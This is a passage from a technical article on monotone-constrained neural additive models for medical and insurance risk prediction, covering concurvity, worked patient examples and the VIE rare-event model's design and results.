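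fᵣ′(x) ≥ fₑ′(x) for every x

The strong version makes the comparison for every patient, whatever the two counts are:

fᵣ′(x) ≥ fₑ′(y) for every x and y

A penalty on a grid can enforce the weak version in the same way as ordinary monotonicity. Chen and Ye (2023) proved in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* that the strong version causes a problem. If the recent curve levels off anywhere, its slope there is zero, so the earlier curve cannot have a positive slope anywhere. The earlier curve may not fall either, so it must be flat, and the number of earlier admissions then has no effect on the prediction. Curves often level off, so separate curves can rarely satisfy the strong version.

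In their credit example, the model counts late payments of 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more. With the weak constraint, one late payment of each kind contributes 0.8, 1.4 and 1.7, for a total of 3.9. If the borrower leaves the mildest one unpaid for another month, the counts become zero, two and one, the contributions become 0, 1.7 and 1.7, and the total falls to 3.4. Paying later lowers the borrower's predicted risk because the mildest category's contribution drops by 0.8, while the middle category's rises by only 0.3.

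Chen and Ye's remedy is to give up separate curves for the variables involved. Their "monotonic groves" have the form

score = b + Σ fₚ(xₚ) + Σ f_q(x_q)

where each fₚ is an ordinary one-variable curve and each f_q is a network that takes a whole group of related variables. The penalty for a group runs over a grid of all the combinations of its variables. With the three late-payment counts in one group, the borrower's score rises from 3.1 to 3.2 after the extra month, as it should. In exchange, a reader who wants to know the effect of nought, one or two late payments of each kind must consult a table of 27 values instead of three short curves. The grid also grows quickly with the size of the group, so the method suits small groups.

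Yes-or-no variables need no groups. Each has only one possible step, so the weak and strong versions of the constraint are the same and only set the order of the step sizes.

### Lung surgery and heart failure

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, tested the model on data from criminology, education, finance and health care. The health-care data covered 470 patients who had lung cancer surgery in Wrocław between 2007 and 2011, 70 of whom died within a year. They constrained three of the model's 16 variables, all yes-or-no symptoms recorded before the operation, so that coughing up blood and breathlessness each added at least as much risk as a cough. They chose this order themselves, stated that they were not medical experts, and invited experts to add further constraints.

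The unconstrained model ranked a cough as more dangerous than either of the other symptoms. The constraint guaranteed the correct order, and the AUC rose from 64.8% to 66.2%. The test set contained only 16 patients who died and 101 who survived, so an AUC near 65% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Moving one patient who died past 23 survivors in the ranking would account for the whole gain. At the chosen threshold, each version missed all 16 deaths and wrongly flagged eight survivors. The case shows that a small dataset can produce an implausible order and that a constraint can correct it without an obvious loss. It is weak evidence about monotone curves, because a yes-or-no symptom has a step rather than a curve.

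Chen and Ye's 2023 paper found a similar result for heart failure, using records of 299 patients. They required anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to add at least as much risk as smoking. In the unconstrained model, high blood pressure and diabetes lowered the predicted risk of death, and smoking was worse than both. The constraint raised the AUC from 89.8% to 90.6% and lowered the error rate from 18.9% to 17.6%, which corresponds to 13 mistakes instead of 14 among 74 test patients. The reversed effects may have been noise, although treatment can also make a real risk factor look protective.

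Chen and Zhang used simulations to show how easily noise alone can reverse a true order. Each simulation generated 10,000 people, with an outcome that truly rises with a count, but more slowly as the count grows. High counts were rare, as they are for most complications and past events. They checked whether the average outcome rose at each step from a count of zero to four. The averages were out of order in 0.7% to 29.8% of simulations, depending on the noise, the flatness of the true curve and the rarity of high counts. With two counts, one of them truly more important, the averages broke the pairwise order in 69.2% of simulations. Monotone constraints are therefore most useful at the sparse end of a variable's range, where an unconstrained curve is fitted to only a few patients.

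### Hypoglycaemia in older adults

Hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, is a common side effect of diabetes treatment. Rong, Si and colleagues (2026) modelled it in *Knowledge-constrained neural additive modeling for hypoglycemia risk stratification in older adults*, using data on 2,603 outpatients with type 2 diabetes. About 15% had a recorded history of hypoglycaemia. The survey was cross-sectional, so the model and its curves describe associations with past episodes rather than future risk.

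The team, with members from departments of geriatrics and endocrinology as well as computer science, reported on three constrained curves. The predicted risk could only rise with age and with the duration of diabetes, and could only fall with age at diagnosis. They built these constraints into the networks instead of using a penalty. They then compared three versions of the model and measured how often each curve ran in the wrong direction:

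| Version | Age | Age at diagnosis | Duration | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6% | 24% | 14% | 0.731 | 0.408 |
| Smoothness penalty | 12% | 31% | 10% | 0.732 | 0.408 |
| Smoothness and monotone constraints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.739 | 0.388 |

Smoothing alone did not make the curves run in the right direction, since a smooth curve can still fall. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, and the authors warn against reading them as a gain in performance. The constraint's effect on accuracy is too small to interpret. The test set held 261 patients, 39 with a history of hypoglycaemia, and retraining the final model with five random seeds gave AUPRCs from 0.385 to 0.420. In cross-validation on the larger development set, AUPRC was slightly higher with the constraint (0.289) than without it (0.277).

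The final prediction is the recalibrated average of the probabilities from five models, each trained on a different part of the data. An average of rising functions also rises, so the monotone constraints still hold. However, the final prediction is no longer additive, because the log-odds of an averaged probability are not a sum of one-variable curves. A doctor who added up the plotted contributions would get only an approximation of the final risk. Averaging the five scores before applying the link function would have kept the sum exact.

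### Sparse and smooth curves in insurance

Insurers, like doctors, have to explain their predictions. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, added three requirements to the neural additive model. For monotonicity they use a lattice for each constrained variable and, after every training step, move its values to the nearest set that is in the right order. For smoothness they add a penalty on the second difference,

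|s(x + h) − 2s(x) + s(x − h)| / h²

which is zero on a straight stretch and large at a sharp bend.

To make the model sparse, they first train ten small models, measure how much each variable's contribution varies between policies, and drop the variables whose curves are nearly flat. They then try adding a joint network for each pair of remaining variables, keep the pairs that improve the predictions most, and retrain everything together.

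Laub and colleagues applied the model to 163,212 Belgian car-insurance policies, using seven of the 11 variables and five pairwise interactions. They constrained only one curve, so that the expected number of claims could not fall with a higher bonus–malus level, a rating that worsens after claims. They chose this direction because actuaries would expect it. The model had a lower prediction error than all six competitors, including an unrestricted neural network. They did not test an unconstrained copy of the model, so the constraint's effect on prediction error can't be determined from these results.

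The interaction pairs also make the curves harder to read. Vehicle age appears in three of the five pairs, so its full effect on a policy is the sum of one curve and three two-way maps. A clinical model with interactions, such as one between age and blood pressure, would have the same drawback.

### Reading one patient's risk

A hypothetical model for predicting death in hospital has four constrained curves and a constant of −3.2. Urea, like creatinine, is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

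| Variable | Direction | Contribution to the log-odds at five values |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | Rises | 45: −0.9; 55: −0.5; 65: 0.0; 75: 0.6; 85: 1.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Falls | 90: 0.8; 110: 0.3; 130: −0.1; 150: −0.2; 170: −0.2 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Rises | 0.8: −0.3; 1.2: −0.1; 2.0: 0.4; 3.0: 0.8; 4.0: 0.9 |
| Urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | Rises | 12: −0.2; 18: −0.1; 30: 0.2; 45: 0.6; 60: 0.8 |

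A 75-year-old has a systolic pressure of 110, a creatinine of 2.0 and a urea nitrogen of 30. The score is

−3.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −1.7

which corresponds to a risk of 15.4%. Age contributes most, followed by creatinine.

If creatinine rises to 3.0 and the other variables stay the same, only the creatinine term changes, from 0.4 to 0.8. The score becomes −1.3 and the risk 21.4%. A further rise to 4.0 adds just 0.1 to the score, because the curve is levelling off, and the risk becomes 23.1%.

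If the designer has trained many copies of the model, reading their curves the same way gives a range of risks. For example, if their contributions at a creatinine of 3.0 run from 0.5 to 1.1 and the other terms agree, the patient's risk lies between 16.8% and 26.9%. Even a precise reading only compares two patients who differ in creatinine alone, and does not predict what would happen if a treatment lowered one patient's creatinine, because additive models learn associations rather than causes.

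### When variables share an effect

Very few patients have a higher creatinine with exactly the same urea, because both rise as the kidneys fail. Mammen and Yu's extreme case would arise if urea was always 15 times creatinine among the training patients. A second model could then move much of the creatinine effect into the urea curve:

| Creatinine / urea nitrogen | 0.8 / 12 | 1.2 / 18 | 2.0 / 30 | 3.0 / 45 | 4.0 / 60 |
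|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, creatinine | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| First model, urea | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second model, creatinine | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second model, urea | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sum in both models | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

All four curves rise, and the two models give every training patient the same risk. But for the 75-year-old whose creatinine goes up to 3.0 while urea stays at 30, the first model predicts 21.4% and the second 16.8%. No training patient had that combination, so we cannot tell from the data which is right.

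This ambiguity is called concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general case. Suppose a function hᵢ of one variable is nearly equal to a sum of functions hⱼ of the other variables. Then, for any number Δ, adding Δhᵢ to the first variable's curve and subtracting the corresponding Δhⱼ from each of the other curves hardly changes the model's predictions.

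The relationship between variables need not be linear, so a table of ordinary correlations can miss it. In one simulation, the outcome depended directly on three variables, one of which was almost exactly the square of a fourth. A NAM trained on the three correct variables had an average test error of 0.528. Replacing that variable with the fourth raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

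Monotone constraints reduce the ambiguity without removing it. Between a creatinine of 2.0 and 3.0, the creatinine and urea curves together must rise by 0.8. Without constraints, the creatinine curve could rise by 5 while the urea curve fell by 4.2. If neither curve may fall, each must rise by between 0 and 0.8, so the patient whose creatinine alone goes up to 3.0 has a predicted risk between 15.4% and 28.9%. The constraints fix the direction of each effect and cap its size at the joint effect, but any split within those limits fits equally well.

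The cap disappears when the constrained directions run opposite to the correlation between the inputs, as in Mammen and Yu's simulations with negatively correlated inputs. The hypoglycaemia model has a version of this problem, because age and age at diagnosis tend to increase together while one curve must rise and the other must fall.

In that model the constraint on a third variable limits how steep the two curves can become. Apart from rounding, a patient's age equals age at diagnosis plus the duration of diabetes. Suppose that the log-odds rise by 0.02 per year of age, fall by 0.03 per year of age at diagnosis, and rise by 0.05 per year of duration. Adding a number c to the first slope and subtracting it from the other two changes the score by

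c × (age − age at diagnosis − duration) = 0

for every patient. The constraints allow any c from −0.02, where the age curve becomes flat, to 0.05, where the duration curve does. Each year of age could therefore add anything from 0 to 0.07 to the log-odds, with no effect on the predictions. Without the constraint on duration, c would have no upper limit.

Regularisation usually picks one solution from such a range, so a curve may look stable and still reflect an arbitrary choice. Rong and colleagues compared the curves from their five training runs and found an average correlation between runs of 0.94 for age at diagnosis, 0.90 for duration and 0.77 for age. The arithmetic link between the three variables may explain some of the variation. The high correlations show that training gave similar shapes each time, but this is weaker evidence for those shapes than it seems when many curves fit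 equally well.

A designer can also penalise concurvity directly. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes adding a penalty to the training objective for correlation between the contributions of different curves. If two variables are identical, this penalty leads the model to use only one, chosen arbitrarily. Monotone constraints make dropping a variable harder to avoid. When two inputs always rise together, the contributions of two rising curves are positively correlated unless one is flat, so the penalty can reach zero only if the model drops one of the variables. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty can leave nonlinear dependence between the curves, because it measures only linear correlation.

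They conclude that experts should see several models that fit about equally well instead of a single best one. For the 75-year-old, a doctor would then see both 21.4% and 16.8% and know that the creatinine curve alone cannot explain the difference.

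## Monotone curves for latent dimensions

A clinician can choose the direction of the curve for creatinine in advance, but nobody can do this for a latent dimension. Variational Inference with Extremals (VIE), the method of Xiu and colleagues, therefore learns the directions. It has an encoder that reduces a patient's record to four latent dimensions, an additive monotone head that turns these into a risk, and a prior that lets a small share of patients lie far from the rest.

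Xiu and colleagues designed VIE for rare events. In a cohort of 10,000 patients with a 1% event rate, only 100 have the event, and a flexible network can easily pick up patterns that those 100 share by chance. Four one-directional curves are less able to fit such patterns in the final step. Qian, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference of Extremes for Rare Event Modeling*, describe a successor to VIE and explain that the prior is based on the idea that extreme values of latent causes lead to extreme events. If this is right, the latent space has a large normal region with hardly any events and a small extreme region where they are common. They call the head a "Monotonic Additive Neural Network".

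### Two assumptions

Xiu and colleagues assume that the contributions of the latent dimensions add up and that each contribution is monotone. Moving z₁ from 0 to 1 therefore changes the score by the same amount whether z₂ is −2 or 3. If that move raises the score, moving z₁ from 1 to 2 cannot lower it.

Models of this kind need one more condition, which Qian and colleagues state explicitly. The latent dimensions must carry everything in the patient's data v that bears on the outcome y, so that

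p(y | v) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z | v) dz

The record can then affect the prediction only through the latent values.

The first two assumptions restrict the head but not the encoder. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients with failing kidneys. An additive model of drug dose and kidney function cannot represent this interaction, but an encoder can return the product of dose and kidney impairment as one latent dimension, and the head then needs only a rising straight line for that dimension. An encoder could even return the risk score itself as z₁, making the other three dimensions unnecessary. Additivity and monotonicity are therefore much weaker claims about patients when the inputs are latent than when they are measured.

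### The additive monotone head

The score is

H(z) = b + Σⱼ aⱼ ∫ hⱼ(s) ds

where b is a constant, the sum runs over the latent dimensions, and each integral runs from a fixed lower limit l to the patient's value zⱼ. Each hⱼ is a neural network with one input and an exponential at its output:

hⱼ(s) = exp(gⱼ(s))

The inner part gⱼ can take any value, but hⱼ is always positive. For example, hⱼ is 0.05 when gⱼ is −3 and 20.1 when gⱼ is 3. The integral therefore grows as zⱼ increases.

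The slope of dimension j's contribution is aⱼhⱼ(zⱼ), which has the same sign as aⱼ everywhere. The risk therefore rises with zⱼ if aⱼ is positive and falls if aⱼ is negative. Training adjusts aⱼ like any other weight, but to reverse a curve it has to take aⱼ through zero, where the dimension briefly contributes nothing. In their supplement, Xiu and colleagues plot the four curves of one trained model, of which one raises the risk and three lower it.

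The size of aⱼ can't be interpreted on its own, because halving aⱼ and doubling hⱼ leaves every patient's score unchanged. The network can double hⱼ by adding ln 2, or 0.69, to gⱼ. The data can therefore determine the product aⱼhⱼ but not the two factors separately. A dimension with aⱼ = 2 is not necessarily more important than one with aⱼ = 0.1. It is better to compare how much each dimension's whole contribution varies between patients.

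The lower limit l is also arbitrary, because b can offset any change in it. Xiu and colleagues set l to −5 and use 100 bins per integral. About one in 3.5 million values from a standard normal distribution falls below −5, so the upper limit is above l for almost every patient. Qian and colleagues keep the same form but start the integrals at 0 and use Wehenkel and Louppe's more accurate quadrature method.

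Qian and colleagues tested their head on sparse data with two simulated latent dimensions, one of which had 99% of its values around −2 and 1% around 2. The true log-odds were z₁³ + 0.5z₂³, and about 2% of cases had the event. In the sparse region, their head followed the true curves better than an ordinary network did. The true curves were additive and rising, so the test favoured the head.

### The complementary log-log link

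VIE does not treat H as log-odds. It uses the complementary log-log link, which gives

risk = 1 − exp(−exp(H))

One way to understand the formula is to think of exp(H) as the expected number of events when events strike independently at random. The probability of no event is then exp(−exp(H)), and the risk is the probability of at least one. Rearranging gives

−ln(1 − risk) = exp(H)

so adding c to H multiplies −ln(1 − risk) by exp(c). In logistic regression, the same step multiplies the odds instead.

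When the risk is low, −ln(1 − risk) is almost equal to the risk itself. At a risk of 1% it is 0.01005. A contribution of c therefore multiplies a small risk by very nearly exp(c), which is easier to explain to a patient than a change in odds. The two links hardly differ for rare events but diverge at high scores:

| Score H | Risk, complementary log-log link | Risk, logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
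| −2 | 12.7% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 88.1% |

Because of this difference, training penalizes a confident false alarm much more heavily in VIE. For a patient without the event, the loss under the complementary log-log link is exp(H), which is 7.4 at a score of 2, while the logistic loss at the same score is 2.1.

The link also arises in the statistics of extremes. Suppose the event happens whenever H plus a random disturbance exceeds zero. If the disturbance follows the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, the probability of the event is exactly 1 − exp(−exp(H)). Qian and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution in their prior but keep the logistic link in their model's head. The choice of link makes little difference when most risks are a few percent.

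### One patient's risk

A hypothetical trained model has the following curves, with h₂, h₃ and h₄ constant to keep the arithmetic simple. The last two columns give the patient's contributions when the integrals start at −5 and at 0, respectively.

| Dimension | aⱼ | hⱼ(s) | Patient's value | Contribution from −5 | Contribution from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | exp(0.5s) | 1.12 | 3.34 | 1.5 |
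| z₂ | −1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| z₃ | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| z₄ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

With l = −5, the constant b is −1.94. It is the score of a patient at −5 in all four dimensions, whose risk would be 13.4%, but no such patient exists. Starting the integrals at 0 changes the constant to −4.6, which is the score of a patient in the middle of every dimension. That patient's risk is

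1 − exp(−exp(−4.6)) = 1 − exp(−0.01005) ≈ 1.0%

For the patient in the table, the score is

−4.6 + 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −3.7

and the risk is 1 − exp(−0.0247), or about 2.4%. The sum of the columns that start at −5 gives the same score.

The four contributions multiply −ln(1 − risk) by 4.48, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.90, for a combined factor of 2.46. Each factor is the same in any order, but the changes in percentage points depend on the order. Applying z₁ first raises the risk by 3.4 points, from 1.0% to 4.4%, while applying it last raises the risk by 1.9 points, from 0.55% to 2.4%.

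The calculation also treats the patient's latent values as known, whereas a variational encoder returns a distribution over them. Qian and colleagues draw several sets of latent values for each patient, compute a risk from each and average the risks. If the contribution of z₁ was equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.0, the two risks would be 1.5% and 4.0%, and their average would be 2.7% instead of 2.4%. Adding up the plotted contributions therefore only approximates the final prediction, as with the averaged hypoglycaemia model, and the approximation worsens as the encoder's distribution widens.

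A doctor can learn from this breakdown that z₁ accounts for the patient's raised risk, but not what to examine or treat, because z₁ has no unit and other latent values might fit the data equally well. To link the latent dimensions to the patient's record, Qian and colleagues rank the inputs by how strongly each depends on a given dimension.

### A prior with a heavy upper tail

The usual bell-shaped prior makes it expensive to place a patient far from the centre. VIE keeps the bell curve for the lower 99% of values and replaces the top 1%, which starts at u = 2.33, with a generalised Pareto distribution. Beyond the threshold,

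P(z > u + t | z > u) = (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its heaviness. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow this distribution. It is useful for rare events because two numbers describe the whole tail, so a model doesn't need many extreme cases to estimate it.

With illustrative values of ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, about one patient in 2,100 would lie above 4, compared with about one in 32,000 under the plain bell curve. This difference affects training through the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which contains the average of −ln p(z). For a latent value of 6, −ln p(z) is 18.9 under the bell curve but 9.9 under the heavier tail, so the encoder can move a few unusual patients far out with a much smaller penalty.

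The monotone head connects these positions to risk, but not always in the direction the theory suggests, because the heavy tail is at the upper end while a curve can rise or fall. Where aⱼ is positive, patients far out in the heavy tail have the highest risk. Where aⱼ is negative, those patients have the lowest risk, and the high-risk patients are in the ordinary lower tail of the bell curve. Three of the four curves fall in the model in Xiu and colleagues' supplement, so only one dimension fits the idea that extreme latent values cause events. Flipping the sign of a falling dimension would make its curve rise but would also move the heavy tail to the lower end.

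Qian and colleagues build their prior differently. They mix a bell curve for normal patients with a Gumbel distribution for extreme ones, giving the bell curve a weight w:

p(z) = w × bell curve + (1 − w) × Gumbel

They chose the Gumbel distribution from the family that describes maxima because it covers every value, whereas the others stop at a limit. Training sets five numbers for each dimension: the weight, two centres and two spreads. If the data have no heavy tail, the prior can return to a plain bell curve. Since the Gumbel part has its own centre, the extreme patients can also form a group on either side of the normal ones, although the group's longer tail always points upwards.

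In a simulation, they compared their prior with two common ways of estimating a distribution from a sample. A single bell curve considerably underestimated the tail. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observation, overfitted the few extreme values in the sample.

Qian and colleagues also treat the latent dimensions as independent in the prior. They considered priors with dependent dimensions but warned that the extra parameters would increase the risk of overfitting when events are rare. With four independent dimensions, about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) of patients would be in the top 1% of at least one.

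### A flexible encoder

A plain variational encoder gives each patient a separate bell curve in each dimension. The VIE encoder reshapes these curves with a normalising flow, a chain of five reversible transformations.

In a common type of flow, each step rescales and shifts one dimension by amounts that depend on the others. For two dimensions, a step might be

new z₂ = m(z₁) + s(z₁) × z₂

where m and s are the outputs of a network. Later steps change the order, so that z₂ can also affect z₁. Each step is reversible, which lets the computer keep track of the probability density. If s = 2, the step spreads the points twice as far apart, so the density halves and its logarithm falls by 0.69. The computer needs this logarithm because the simple formula for the Kullback–Leibler penalty works only when both distributions are bell curves. With a flow and a heavy-tailed prior, it instead averages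 ln q(z | v) − ln p(z) over sampled latent values.

The flow matters to the head because it can stretch the upper end of a dimension, which helps the latent values fill the prior's heavy tail, and because it can make the dimensions depend on one another for a single patient. For example, if a blood test is missing, the encoder's output might leave it unclear whether z₁ or z₂ is high but clear that one of them is. The contribution of z₁ could then lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and that of z₂ between 0 and 1, while the two always add up to 1.5, so the patient's total risk would be certain. Showing a separate uncertainty range for each curve would hide this and make the prediction look less reliable than it is.

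Qian and colleagues mention flows as an option for such cases, but use normal distributions in their own encoder because these performed well in their experiments.

### Matching the latent values to the prior

The Kullback–Leibler penalty compares each patient's latent distribution with the prior separately. VIE also penalises the difference between the prior and q(z), the distribution of latent values over all patients together.

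The two penalties measure different things. Averaged over patients, the first equals

average KL(q(z | v) ‖ p(z)) = I(v; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where I(v; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the latent values reveal about the patient's data. Take one dimension with a standard bell-shaped prior, and let the encoder give each patient a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the centres themselves follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.75, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The population then matches the prior perfectly and the second term is zero, but the average penalty is still 0.69, all of it for information about individual patients. Increasing the first penalty would therefore discourage the encoder from separating patients at all, whereas the extra penalty only corrects the shape of the whole population.

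Matching the latent dimension to a standard normal distribution gives the head's horizontal axis a fixed scale. If the match holds, a latent value of 2.33 puts a patient in the top 1% of the population, and the curve has plenty of data behind it near 0 and little near 5. Without the match, the encoder could place every patient between 7 and 8 and still predict well, but a value's position on the axis would not show whether it was common or rare. Even a good match does not show what the dimension measures.

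Computing the mismatch is difficult because q(z) is an average over every patient's distribution. A standard solution uses the fact that, for any function T,

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) ≥ 1 + E_q[T(z)] − E_p[exp(T(z))]

The averages E_q and E_p can be estimated from samples, which are easy to draw from the encoder and the prior. The two sides are equal when T(z) = ln(q(z)/p(z)). A second network can therefore learn T by making the right-hand side as large as possible, while the encoder learns to make it small. For example, if the latent values follow a bell curve centred at 1 instead of 0, the best choice is T(z) = z − 0.5, and the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the true divergence.

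### The training objective

Training combines these parts by maximising, on average over patients,

E[ln p(y | z)] − β KL(q(z | v) ‖ p(z)) − λ KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the head predicts the outcome from the sampled latent values. The weights β and λ set the strength of the two penalties.

The choice of β is critical when events are rare. With β = 1, the sum of the first two terms cannot exceed ln p(y) for any patient, where p(y) is the average probability of that patient's outcome over the whole prior. This limit does not depend on the patient's data, so a model could reach the best possible value by predicting the overall event rate for everyone. Training would then not push the encoder to use the records, so β must be below 1 for the encoder to learn anything.

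At a 1% event rate, β has to be far below 1. A model that predicts 1% for everyone has an average loss of 0.056 per patient, so even perfect predictions could reduce the first term by only 0.056. The informative dimension in the previous example adds a penalty of 0.69 before weighting by β, so β would have to be below about 0.08 for that dimension to reduce the total loss.

Qian and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the prediction term by the number of patients without the event divided by the number with it. At a 1% event rate the factor is 99, which has the same effect as a β of about 0.01. Because the factor applies to all patients, it does not make the model overestimate risk, as giving extra weight only to patients with the event would. They justify the trade-off with the information bottleneck, a principle for finding latent values that keep as much information as possible about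 the outcome and as little as possible about everything else in the input.

### No reconstruction of the record

Unlike a variational autoencoder, VIE has no term in its objective for rebuilding the patient's data, and therefore no decoder for the record.

Such a reconstruction term could easily dominate training when events are rare. If the latent dimensions let a decoder predict one laboratory value with half its usual standard deviation, the term would improve by 0.69 per patient, about 12 times as much as perfect outcome predictions could add to the objective at a 1% event rate. A record can have hundreds of entries, so at equal weights the latent dimensions would mostly describe common variation between patients, such as differences in height or routine blood counts, whether or not it affected the risk.

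Without the term, however, a patient with kidney failure and a patient with severe pneumonia can have the same four latent values if their risks are equal. The head would then give both patients the same four contributions.

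## What the rare-event experiments showed

Xiu and colleagues compared VIE with six other methods on four groups of patients. They also ran a simulation to find out which parts of the model were responsible for its performance.

### Patients and competing methods

Two of the cohorts came from the Duke University Health System. One consisted of patients admitted with a positive COVID-19 test, and the other of general inpatients. The third contained breast cancer patients from SEER, a public US cancer registry, and the fourth came from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which covers sleep disorders and cardiovascular disease.

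| Cohort | Patients | Inputs | Outcome | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 25,315 | 1,268 | Death | 2.6% |
| COVID-19 | 25,315 | 1,268 | Death or ventilation | 8% |
| Duke inpatients | 67,655 | 73 | Death or transfer to intensive care within 12 to 168 hours | 1–5% |
| SEER breast cancer | 68,082 | 789 | Death within 3 or 11 months | 1–5% |
| Sleep study | 5,026 | 206 | Event within 600 days | 5% |

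A longer time window includes more events, so the inpatient and cancer cohorts each provide tests at several event rates. Xiu and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of each cohort to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing.

The simplest competitor was LASSO, a linear model with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to zero. Another was an ordinary neural network, trained with resampling and reweighting to compensate for the shortage of events. Three others change the training loss. Importance weighting gives more weight to patients with the event, and focal loss gives more weight to patients whom the model still predicts badly. With focal loss's usual setting, a patient whose actual outcome has a predicted probability of 0.9 counts for 1% of the normal loss. LDAM requires the model to separate the rarer outcome by a wider margin. The last competitor, Deep SVDD, learns what typical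 patients look like and treats outliers as likely events.

### Results on patient data

| Outcome | VIE, AUC | Best competitor, AUC | VIE, AUPRC | Best competitor, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, death | 0.883 | 0.862 (network) | 0.268 | 0.238 (focal loss) |
| COVID-19, death or ventilation | 0.867 | 0.860 (importance weighting) | 0.535 | 0.542 (LASSO) |
| Inpatients, 12 hours | 0.840 | 0.824 (network) | 0.100 | 0.093 (network) |
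| Inpatients, 24 hours | 0.818 | 0.806 (network) | 0.150 | 0.141 (network) |
| Inpatients, 48 hours | 0.793 | 0.785 (LDAM) | 0.179 | 0.159 (LASSO and network) |
| Inpatients, 168 hours | 0.780 | 0.774 (LDAM) | 0.240 | 0.221 (network) |
| Breast cancer, 3 months | 0.895 | 0.893 (LDAM) | 0.189 | 0.177 (LDAM) |
| Breast cancer, 11 months | 0.862 | 0.861 (LDAM) | 0.345 | 0.332 (LDAM) |
| Sleep study, 600 days | 0.778 | 0.755 (LDAM) | 0.196 | 0.182 (network) |

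VIE had the best score in 17 of the 18 comparisons. For COVID-19 deaths, its AUPRC of 0.268 was about ten times what a random ranking would achieve at a 2.6% event rate. However, LASSO scored nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.856 and an AUPRC of 0.235.

The exception was the combined COVID-19 outcome, for which LASSO had a higher AUPRC than VIE (0.542 against 0.535) but a lower AUC (0.853 against 0.867). AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so LASSO was probably slightly better at ordering the patients with the highest scores, and VIE at ordering the rest. A hospital that could closely monitor only a few patients would have had no reason to prefer VIE for this outcome.

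Xiu and colleagues report that VIE's lead was larger when events were rarer, and the AUCs support this. VIE's AUC was 0.021 higher than the best competitor's for COVID-19 deaths but only 0.007 higher for the more common combined outcome. Among the inpatients, the lead shrank steadily from 0.016 at 12 hours to 0.006 at 168 hours. The AUPRCs show no such trend. VIE's relative gain in AUPRC for inpatients was about 8% at 12 hours, 6% at 24, 13% at 48 and 9% at 168.

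Deep SVDD did badly on all three cohorts for which Xiu and colleagues report its results, with AUCs from 0.551 to 0.644. They conclude that treating these rare events as outliers is inappropriate. VIE also assumes that events occur at the extremes, but it learns from the outcomes which directions in the latent space matter, whereas Deep SVDD treats any unusual patient as at risk.

### How certain the lead is

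The methods are hard to compare precisely because the test data contain few events. A fifth of the COVID-19 cohort is about 5,060 patients, of whom about 130 died. With so few deaths, an AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as VIE's lead over the ordinary network. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both methods ranked the same patients. VIE had its largest lead in AUC, 0.023, in the sleep study, but that test set contained only about 50 events, so the standard error there is about 0.04.

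The 17 wins are also not independent, because an inpatient who died within 12 hours counts as an event at 24, 48 and 168 hours too. A method that happens to rank that patient well gains in all four tests.

Xiu and colleagues averaged each score over bootstrap samples, which redraw patients at random with replacement. They also compared VIE with LDAM, the method they rank second overall, in a five-fold comparison on the COVID-19 cohort, which splits the patients into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The difference in AUC had a p-value of 0.093, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about one such experiment in 11.

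With only five folds, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. But any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, so the results of the folds are less independent than standard tests assume, which tends to make p-values too small. Overall, VIE is probably a little better than LDAM on these patients.

Each cohort's training and test patients came from the same source, and the random split mixed earlier and later admissions. The COVID-19 result therefore doesn't show how VIE would perform at another hospital or on patients admitted after treatment changed.

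### The simulation

The simulation used real patient measurements from the Framingham study, a long-running study of cardiovascular disease, but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. Xiu and colleagues drew a survival time for each patient from the formula

T = (−ln U / (λ exp(g(x))))^(1/ν)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, λ and ν are constants, and g(x) is either a linear function of the patient's measurements or a neural network with random weights. A patient has the event if T is less than a chosen time t₀, and changing t₀ changes the event rate.

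Since −ln U follows the standard exponential distribution, the true risk is

P(T < t₀) = 1 − exp(−λt₀^ν exp(g(x)))

This is the complementary log-log form that VIE uses, with H = g(x) + ln λ + ν ln t₀. If the encoder returned g(x) as one latent dimension, the head could reproduce the true risk exactly, with a rising straight line for that dimension and flat curves for the others. The simulation therefore suits VIE, although the choice of link matters little at the main experiment's 1% event rate.

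Xiu and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times and compared VIE with four variants. The table gives the average AUCs when g is a random network.

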